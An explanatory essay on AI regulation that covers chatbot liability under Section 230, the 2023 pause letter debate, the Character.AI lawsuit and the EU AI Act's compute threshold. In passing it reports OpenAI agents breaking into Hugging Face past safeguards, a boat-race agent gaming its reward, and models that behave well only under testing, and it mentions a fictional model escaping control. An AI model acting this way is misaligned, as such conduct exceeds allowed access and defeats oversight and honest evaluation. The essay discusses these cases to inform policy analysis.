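Jamison's history is also a warning for Ramzanali and Wheeler. The 1996 Act made local telephone companies share their networks, and officials, companies and courts spent years arguing over the terms. Regulators would find it even harder to set a fair price for access to a model that its developer replaces every few months. It would be simpler to ban companies from cutting off customers for competing with them.

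Wheeler says open access has to come before safety regulation because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But auditors and competitors need different kinds of access. Congress could make a company admit auditors without making it sell to its rivals. Selling to rivals would also reveal little about a model the company uses only internally, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. A duty to serve everyone could conflict with keeping a dangerous model away from criminals, so Wheeler makes an exception for safety and national security.

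### Who is responsible for what a model writes

Social media companies mostly publish what their users write, but a chatbot writes its own replies. Appel (2024) notes in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that people talk to the chatbot itself, while a social network connects them to each other. Developers also train a model to refuse certain requests, so they moderate most of its output before anybody sees it, whereas social networks usually remove a post after it appears.

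Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal conviction. The developer built the system that composed the sentence, and no other person wrote it, so it is hard to see who else provided the information.

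The developer could argue that its model only rearranges what people wrote in the training data, or that the user's prompt produced the reply. These arguments are stronger when a chatbot accurately quotes a libellous web page than when it invents a criminal conviction. In 2024, Appel described liability for generative AI as legally uncertain, and the Supreme Court has not yet settled the question. At a hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection would not cover text written by AI.

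Even without Section 230, a victim has to win under ordinary law. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for libel after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the claim, the company had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that it was negligent or that he had lost anything.

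If the narrow reading of Section 230 is right, "light-touch" regulation would be stricter for AI than it was for websites. Congress shielded websites from general law in 1996, but AI developers would have no such shield unless Congress passed one. Thierer's argument that existing law can handle AI's harms is therefore stronger than the same argument about social media, as long as Congress leaves that law in place.

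### Speed and warnings from developers

Wheeler told Frazier and colleagues that the telephone took 125 years to reach a billion people, while Android took less than six. The comparison exaggerates the change, because telephone companies had to run wires to homes, while Android relied on networks others had already built. But AI has the same advantage as Android. ChatGPT gained over 100 million users in two months because people could use it on devices they already owned.

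Collingridge thought that a technology becomes difficult to control once society depends on it, and a technology can have many users before that happens. Businesses are adopting AI slowly, so legislators may have more time to deal with its effects on employment, for example, than one would guess from the number of users. Cyberattacks do not depend on how fast businesses adopt AI, so legislators have less time to deal with them.

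Another difference is that many AI developers warn that their own products could be disastrous, whereas AT&T warned of danger from other companies' equipment. Wheeler's objection to licences shows how AI companies could also benefit from rules they ask for. In the Carterfone case, the FCC sensibly tested AT&T's warning against the evidence at a hearing.

The warnings could also matter in court. Under negligence law, a company is usually liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. A developer that has spent years warning the public about a particular kind of catastrophe would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it.

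### Whether to wait for the first effect

Wheeler's advice to regulate effects assumes that society can still respond after those effects appear. People alarmed about AI reply that its first serious effect may be irreversible. After the Titanic sank, Congress could pass a radio law and ships could keep sailing. If somebody used a model to make a pandemic virus, or if a model like Agent-4 in *AI 2027* escaped human control, it might be too late to regulate. Even without a disaster, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

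When Wheeler gave this advice in 2019, he told readers that research on human-like AI was moving more slowly than people feared. That reassurance is much less convincing now. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), he and Bill Baer, a former head of federal antitrust enforcement, still called concentrated corporate power a more immediate risk than loss of control. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

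Sceptics answer that nobody knows how to write a rule against an effect that nobody has seen. Such a rule may miss the real danger. For example, a limit on the size of models would miss it if small models turned out to be just as dangerous. A rule may also do harm by delaying a useful medicine or by leaving the technology to a few licensed companies. Thierer adds that governments cannot forecast every problem, and that trying to do so would protect existing industries from new ones.

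This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against rules that help people find out what the danger is. A requirement to test a model and report the results does not depend on predicting which disaster will occur. It costs money and may fail if a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, but legislators can easily drop it if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Stopping development altogether would do far more harm if the fear were mistaken, so it needs much stronger evidence.

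### Whether regulation explains Europe's weaker technology industry

In early 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit that far-reaching digital regulation had held Europe back, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Thierer makes the same argument in more detail in the R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future*. He says that America and Europe had similar talent and leading companies three decades ago, but that Europe then regulated more heavily, and by 2024, 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American. The R Street Institute reported him giving the same figure in 2025 for the largest AI companies, which is a different claim.

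Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, rejects the causal claim in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that American companies succeeded because of more fundamental features of the country's legal and technological system, which Europe has not managed to copy. Besides market size and venture capital, one likely reason is America's more forgiving bankruptcy law.

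The timing mostly supports her. Google, Amazon and Facebook had dominated European markets for years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018 and the EU adopted its main laws on large platforms in 2022. China also fits Thierer's argument poorly, because it produced very large internet companies while controlling online speech far more tightly than Europe does, although it also kept out many American competitors.

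Thierer can reply that European regulation was already heavier in the 1990s. The EU passed a data protection directive in 1995, and in 1999 Ira Magaziner, who had led work on Clinton's Framework, complained that European privacy boards would be bureaucratic and unpredictable. This may have discouraged some investors, but one privacy directive probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two continents' industries.

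Even if Bradford is right, a particular rule may still do harm. In 2023 Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries but not in the EU, reportedly because of privacy rules, and Europeans got it two months later. A delay like that does a little harm, and legislators would do better to estimate the harm from each rule than to ask whether regulation in general is good for innovation.

### Aviation and biotechnology

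Congress regulated aviation before most people had flown. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the Air Commerce Act followed in 1926, when only a few thousand Americans a year travelled by airline. The Act required licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft. Manufacturers had asked for federal rules because crashes were frightening off customers and investors.

In 1938 Congress also gave officials control of fares and routes. Over the next forty years they let in no new major airlines, which fits Wheeler's objection to licences. Congress began abolishing those controls in 1978 but kept the safety rules. Aviation therefore suggests that governments can require strict safety checks without also deciding who may compete, though the checks still cost money. The example is less helpful for thinking about catastrophe, because regulators improved their rules by investigating crashes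 and could try again after each one.

Biotechnologists acted before anyone had been hurt. Scientists learned to splice genes into bacteria in 1973, and in July 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Riskier experiments required stronger containment, and the NIH banned a few.

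The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in early 1979, less than three years after issuing them. The NIH could move much faster than Congress did with the Delaney Clause because its rules were conditions on grants, which it could change without new legislation. Nobody can say whether the precautions prevented a disaster or were unnecessary, but if they were unnecessary, the burden they imposed was at least temporary.

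In 1986, once companies had products to sell, the White House decided that agencies would mostly regulate biotechnology under existing laws, according to each product's use. The drug regulator oversaw genetically engineered drugs, and the pesticide regulator oversaw engineered pesticides. Biotechnology had precautionary rules for experiments while the dangers were unknown, and later something close to Wheeler's regulation of effects.

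AI would be harder to govern this way. The NIH could influence most university laboratories by threatening to withdraw their grants, but the leading AI companies raise their own money and are racing each other. A regulator would need a new law to have similar power over them.

### Which lessons survive

The best-supported lesson from the telephone is that somebody must be able to change a law's categories when they no longer fit the technology. The FCC could do this before 1996 but not afterwards, and since the end of *Chevron*, an agency can no longer count on judges to accept its new interpretation of an old law. If Congress wants a regulator to update the definition of a frontier model, it should say so explicitly in the statute.

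Wheeler is right that the early internet depended on open access to telephone lines, which is a good reason to watch the markets for chips and cloud computing but a weaker one to treat competing model developers as common carriers. Regulating effects, as he prefers, works well for fraud, discrimination and other harms that authorities can see and correct.

Thierer's case for permissionless innovation is most persuasive for applications built on existing models, where there are many newcomers and most mistakes do limited harm. We can learn little from the 1990s about whether to extend it to frontier models, because people building websites then did not have to worry that a site might help someone make a biological virus. The NIH's rules are a better precedent for those models, because the agency imposed them before an accident, matched them to the risk of each experiment, and loosened them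 when the evidence improved.

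## The 2023 pause letter, and whether existing harms should come first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, roughly as gene-splicing researchers had paused some of their own experiments in 1974. Within days, some of the researchers whose work the letter cited replied that the urgent problem was the harm AI companies were already doing, and legislators have heard both arguments since.

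### The letter and the reply

The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and every major developer would join. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

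More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, a few weeks before it was published. His foundation was also a major donor to FLI, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that language models string together plausible text without understanding it, and that ever larger models would repeat the prejudices in their training data. All four rejected the letter. In a joint reply published by Gebru's research organisation, the DAIR Institute (2023), they accused the signatories of fearmongering about imaginary "digital minds" while ignoring exploited workers,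 the taking of other people's data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold companies responsible for what their products generate.

The reply's claim that the letter covered none of these ongoing harms was too strong. The signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and they wanted developers to be liable for harm, though they ignored discrimination and the treatment of workers. Both groups also favoured watermarks on synthetic media and objected to leaving major decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders".

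Mitchell also objected, in comments to Reuters, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Any government that tried to impose the pause would have needed a way to measure a model's power before the model existed.

### What happened instead of a pause

No such pause took place. In May, Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter. In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), Max Tegmark, FLI's president, emphasised a different aim, letting people voice fears about AI without ridicule. The letter did well by that standard. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that its organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped normalise deep fears about AI.

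On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement did not call for any particular action, so people who favoured different policies could easily sign it, and Altman and Hassabis could sign without promising to change anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy.

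Governments paid attention for a while. That autumn the president of the European Commission discussed the risk in her annual address, and in November Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Safety was still a main theme at the next year's summit in Seoul, but by the Paris summit of February 2025, Brookings notes, policymakers had moved away from existential risk. FLI responded with a stronger demand in September 2025, publishing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

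### Reasons to start with existing harms

Existing harms are certain. If someone uses AI to put a woman's face into a pornographic video, she has already been harmed. Officials can count the complaints, try a rule, and see whether the number falls. But certainty isn't the only thing that makes a danger important. Governments license nuclear power stations to prevent accidents that will probably never happen at most of them, and few people would want regulation to begin only after an accident.

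The victims of existing harms are also identifiable. The DAIR Institute reply names immigrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering what models produce, and artists whose work companies have taken, and argues that such people should have a say in the rules. Unlike the victims of a future disaster, they can testify and sue. But future victims' lives are worth just as much, and preventing a disaster is no less useful because nobody knows whom it would harm. Identifiable victims matter more as sources of information, because they can tell legislators what went wrong and how a company responded to complaints.

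Another argument is that attention and money are limited, which is Brookings's main reason for putting urgent harms first. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies that scarcity is a reason for the two camps to work together, since separate groups of specialists would duplicate each other's work. This is sensible advice for a research institute, but it is less helpful to a committee chairman who has time for only one hearing and must choose its subject.

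Some people also argue that rules for present systems prepare governments for more powerful ones. Agencies would hire people who understand AI, and companies would get used to inspections. Only some of this experience would carry over. An inspector can check hiring software for discrimination by comparing the scores it gives to similar men and women, but this does not teach her to spot a model that behaves well only during tests. She may not have time to learn that if AGI is three years away.

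### AGI as an illusion, and who profits from it

Milton Mueller thinks that fear of AGI has given AI governance a false urgency. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) introduced the first version, released in May 2024, as an attack on three connected fallacies. The first is the belief that a machine can have general intelligence, rather than skill at particular tasks. The second is anthropomorphism, in which people credit machines with desires and an instinct for self-preservation. The third is the assumption that a machine that calculates better than people will therefore gain power over physical resources and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject this assumption.

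Mueller's point about anthropomorphism is a fair criticism of many stories about AI, but the danger does not depend on machines having desires. Brookings agrees that AI systems are tools with no purposes of their own but still considers them risky. It cites a program that developers trained to collect as many points as possible in a computer boat race, expecting it to win, which instead went round in circles collecting points and never finished. OpenAI's models likewise did not have to want anything in a human sense to get around the safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face. Mueller's third point is stronger, because breaking into one company is far less than having power over a society.

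The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is more interested in who gains from the promise of AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that will solve everything seems to justify any harm done in the meantime. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has defended the energy use of data centres by arguing that people will not organise to stop climate change, so AGI is the best hope. Investors who are told that AGI is near pay for more computing power, which strengthens the few companies that already have the most. Nurses and parents, who know hospitals and schools well, lose influence over how AI is used there.

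AI Now also offers a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed even by its own standards. This is a good reason to ask for evidence before paying for promised technology, but a weaker reason to dismiss today's systems, which can already do many things that the programme could not. AI Now cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, but the survey is over a year old and its result does not rule out reaching AGI by other methods.

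According to AI Now, warnings of extinction help the companies too, by making flawed products look all-powerful and by encouraging a race with China. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that the panic about AI differs from an ordinary moral panic, in which newspapers and politicians exaggerate the threat from some group of outsiders. With AI, the paper says, much of the alarm comes from the people selling the product, whose warnings also advertise how powerful it is.

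But a company can profit from saying something true. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and suggested that such talk helped technology firms. Price objects that the journal questioned scientists' motives without assembling comparable expertise to show that they were wrong. Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell are academics, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

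AI Now gives legislators good reason to discount what AI companies say about AGI, both the promises and the warnings. Legislators can still consult independent experts, but those experts disagree with one another. AI Now's objection to existing harms holds even if the companies are right about when AGI will arrive, because the possibility that a machine might cure cancer in 2030 does not excuse a company for breaking privacy law in 2026.

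### Why some people would act before there is any harm

Price summarises the opposing case in the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency room doctors apply this rule when they treat many patients with chest pain as possible heart attacks, knowing that most of them are not having one.

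His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated closer to 1 in 100. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two of them in 135 flights.

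NASA had a procedure for hearing the engineers' warning, though the procedure failed. Price points out that no similar institutions existed for AI when he was writing. Such institutions take time to create. After the 2003 blackout, Americans waited almost four years for binding standards on the power grid. If the warnings about AI are right, a legislature that waits for proof may have no agency ready to act on it.

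The case is stronger when the harm is irreversible. Nobody can compensate people killed by an engineered pandemic, and in the worst outcome no government would survive to learn from the mistake.

One objection to this principle is that if a big enough disaster justifies action at any probability, anyone can demand anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. Price accepts the objection in general but says it does not apply here, because the probabilities AI experts give are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%.

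That figure is an opinion that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. Price's principle is also only a reason for a government to take the danger seriously, and choosing what to do about it is much harder.

### An expected-value example

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes for the next ten years. One pays investigators to pursue AI fraud, which would otherwise cost the public $2 billion. The investigators are confident they can prevent a tenth of it, saving the public $200 million.

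The other programme tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its expected saving is the probability of a catastrophe, times the loss it would cause, times the share of the risk that the programme removes. The figures below are invented.

| Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Loss if it happens | Share of the risk removed | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 trillion | 10% | $1 billion |
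| 0.1% | $1 trillion | 10% | $100 million |
| 1% | $100 billion | 10% | $100 million |
| 1% | $1 trillion | 1% | $100 million |

With the figures in the top row, testing saves five times as much as the fraud programme. If any one of the three figures is ten times smaller, testing saves half as much as the fraud programme. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and testing removes a tenth of the risk, the two programmes save the same amount when the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 500.

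Most public argument is about the first two columns, but the third matters just as much and people know the least about it. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% should still choose the fraud programme if testing would not reduce that chance. A bad programme could even increase the risk, for example by convincing two governments that they are in a race.

Whether existing harms should come first also depends on when AGI might arrive. If the danger cannot arise for eight years, and a testing office opened in the fifth year would be just as effective, the government loses nothing by dealing with fraud first. If the danger could arise in three years and the office takes two years to set up, the government has to start on it almost immediately. Two people who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore set different priorities because their forecasts differ.

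Averages don't show how quickly losses occur. A loss of $1 trillion in one week would do more damage than the same loss spread over a century. Dollars are also a poor measure of deaths, and the example leaves out who bears the loss. Voters may reasonably feel that the government owes more to people whom companies are harming now and whom existing laws are meant to protect.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

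Those arguing about priorities often assume that people who worry about extinction will worry less about discrimination or fraud. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025).

The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June, balancing the samples for political ideology and gender. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about either present problems, such as bias, or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the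 answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. Later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential disaster, and more likely to cause them.

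One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The effect did not appear in the third, larger experiment, so it may have been chance.

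The study shows that reading a few alarming headlines does not make ordinary people stop caring about present harms. It cannot show what years of such headlines do, or how legislators divide their time. A participant can rate both risks highly, but a legislator who spends a month on a bill about pandemics has a month less for a bill about deepfakes. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

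To test whether the 2023 warnings distracted legislators from existing harms, researchers would have to compare hearings, bills, budgets and staff before and after the warnings, and estimate what would have happened without them. Congress's record is weak evidence against the claim. Two years after the extinction statement, it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual deepfakes and other intimate images, but it had passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk. Congress might still have done more about existing harms if it had heard less about extinction.

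Campaigners have reason to worry that talk of extinction does not move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such messages have failed to produce a lasting public movement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and people who express concern in a survey may not act on it. Still, campaigners for a law against catastrophic risk may win support more easily by working with people who want protection from existing harms.

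### Ways to avoid the choice

The AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such an alliance in *Bridging the gap* (2021), two years before the pause letter. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons without trying to settle the deeper dispute. For example, a civil rights group might support independent audits of a model because it fears discrimination, while an alarmed researcher supports the same audits to check whether the model can design weapons.

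FLI tried something similar in October 2023, when it and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, published a joint letter asking for three American policies to address both present and future harms. The shared list that Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters drew up in 2025 is another example. The overlap between the pause letter and the reply to it is an unintended one.

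These agreements become harder to keep once somebody has to write the details:

| Shared measure | Use against existing harms | Use against catastrophic risk | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Finding discrimination in hiring or lending | Finding dangerous abilities before release | Whether to audit widely used products or only the most capable models |
| Incident reports | Showing which products injure people | Revealing near misses | Whether a company must report an event that hurt nobody |
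| Whistleblower protection | Exposing hidden injuries or misuse of data | Exposing unsafe models used only inside a company | Whether it covers a danger when no law has been broken |
| Liability | Compensating victims | Giving developers a reason to take care | Whether any company could pay for a catastrophe |

The first dispute is the most serious. A small program that rejects job applicants may do a lot of harm with very little computing power, so a law that covers only the largest models would miss it, while one that covers every program used in hiring would miss a powerful unreleased model. Legislators can write both kinds of rule, but then they have to find time and money for both, which is the problem the alliance was supposed to avoid.

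The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between existing harms and existential risk. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), she distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful system suddenly overwhelms humanity, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption gradually weaken the institutions that hold a society together. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which this one cannot recover.

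If she is right, a law against AI-generated disinformation also reduces catastrophic risk, and existing harms deserve more weight than the damage to their immediate victims would justify. But nobody has measured how close a society is to such a breaking point, and people adapt to some harms, as they did to email spam. A legislature that accepted her whole argument would still need separate protection against sudden catastrophes, which might happen even while its courts and newspapers were working well.

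A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* also proposes starting from interests the law already protects, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. Legislators would use these to work out what companies owe people across different kinds of AI. The article discusses the attack on Hugging Face alongside the death of a boy who had been talking to a chatbot. This approach does not require a definition of AGI and would still apply as the technology changes, but it gives less guidance on how much to spend on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

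### What the Garcia case could and could not reach

Sewell Setzer was a fourteen-year-old in Florida who used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. He became deeply attached to one of the characters and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had business ties to them. She argued that the app was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn parents of the danger.

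Garcia sued under negligence, product liability and Florida's consumer protection law, so the case did not need an AI statute. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to accept this at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, at least where her complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

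Under pressure from this lawsuit and others like it, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under eighteen from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, Homeland Security Newswire reports, a little over 22 months after Sewell's death. That was faster than the social media cases, in which the states took about three years to get a settlement from Meta.

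The settlement also ended the case before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. No appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech, so other judges do not have to follow Conway's decision. The settlement bound only its parties, so Character.AI's competitors did not have to change anything. Most importantly, the lawsuit came after Garcia's son had died. A rule already in force, such as a duty to test companion chatbots for their effects on vulnerable teenagers, might have protected him.

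Her case also had features that a catastrophe might lack. She knew which product her son had used, his messages were available as evidence, and at least one defendant was rich enough to pay a large award. If an unknown attacker used a copied open-weight model to start an epidemic, the victims might never learn which model it was. Even if they did, the damages could exceed the value of every company involved.

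Sewell's death was an irreversible harm from a product already on sale, so it belongs among the existing harms. But he started using Character.AI only in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter and the reply to it. Neither document mentioned that teenagers might become dependent on a chatbot. The closest passage was a warning in the reply that people would be deceived into thinking there was a sentient being behind the text.

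## The European Union's AI Act and its revisions

The European Union put rules for existing harms and rules for catastrophic risk into one statute, the AI Act of 2024. Under the original timetable, officials were to begin enforcing most of both in August 2026. The EU kept that date for the rules on the most powerful models but gave companies that sell AI for hiring, lending or marking exams another sixteen months.

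### Sorting AI by its use

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, much as Wheeler had advised American legislators to regulate effects. The Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as using AI to recognise employees' emotions at work. It allows "high-risk" uses on certain conditions. These uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and helping to decide who gets a loan, as well as AI in products such as surgical robots. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly need only a label, and the Act imposes no new requirements on spam filters and most other AI.

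A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will have to look for ways the software could harm people, check its training data for bias, keep technical records, and design it so that a person can overrule it. An employer who uses the software will have to assign trained staff to supervise it. In most of these cases the seller will check its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

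This scheme depended on knowing what an AI system was for. In November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the proposal, OpenAI released ChatGPT. People could use it to rank job applicants or to write poems, so nobody could classify it by its use. The FCC's Computer I rules had failed for a similar reason, and the FCC took nine years to replace them. EU legislators, however, could still change their law before passing it.

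In June 2023 the Parliament voted to add duties for developers of large models, however people used the models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that November and called for codes of conduct instead, partly because they feared for European start-ups such as the French company Mistral. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

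The added chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every developer of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These extra duties apply even if the model is open-weight. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's examples of systemic risk, which include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

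### The compute threshold

Under the Act, officials presume that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it. American states later chose a threshold ten times higher. A developer can calculate how many operations training will take before it begins, which partly answers Mitchell's complaint that nobody could tell which models would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

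A common estimate of training computation is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold. A third more text may make the model slightly better, but it is unlikely to make a safe model dangerous. A developer who wanted to avoid the extra duties could stop at 16 trillion tokens.

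Some very capable models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so its estimated training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that briefly alarmed investors in American AI companies because it seemed to rival OpenAI's best at a much lower cost.

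A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. The computation used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with less. The table assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is close to some researchers' estimates, and that the largest model starts exactly at the threshold.

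| Years later | Largest model (FLOP) | Needed to match the original model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the largest model uses 125 times the threshold. A company that started with a hundredth of the leader's compute and grew at the same rate would also exceed it. But somebody could build a model as capable as the original with less than a twenty-fifth of the threshold. An unchanged threshold would therefore be too strict on companies far behind the leaders and too lenient on efficient developers.

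Raising the threshold would fix only the first of these problems. The Act defines the abilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, an older model can drop out of the group without becoming any safer. That makes sense if society has strengthened its defences in the meantime, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope, but not if the model could already help somebody make a biological weapon and the defences have not improved.

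Training computation also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. A small model trained on data about viruses could be more useful to a terrorist than a huge one trained on novels. A developer can also make a model more capable after training by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each problem. Computation is therefore a poor way to decide which models are safe, but it is still a reasonable way to choose which to examine first, since officials can estimate it early and the largest models tend to be the most capable.

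### How officials can update the law

The Act lets officials correct for models that the threshold misclassifies. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk after considering, for example, how many people use it, how independently it works and which tools it can reach. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a copy of this part of the Act, sets out these criteria. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model poses no such risk.

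The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a "delegated act", a rule it makes under powers the legislature has given it. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If the computation used to train the largest model grows fivefold a year, it would slightly more than double during a six-month wait. Congress never gave the FCC such a clear power over its 1996 categories. The Commission got this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

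The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in the same way, as long as they fall within areas the Act already covers. It cannot add a new ban or move a deadline without new legislation.

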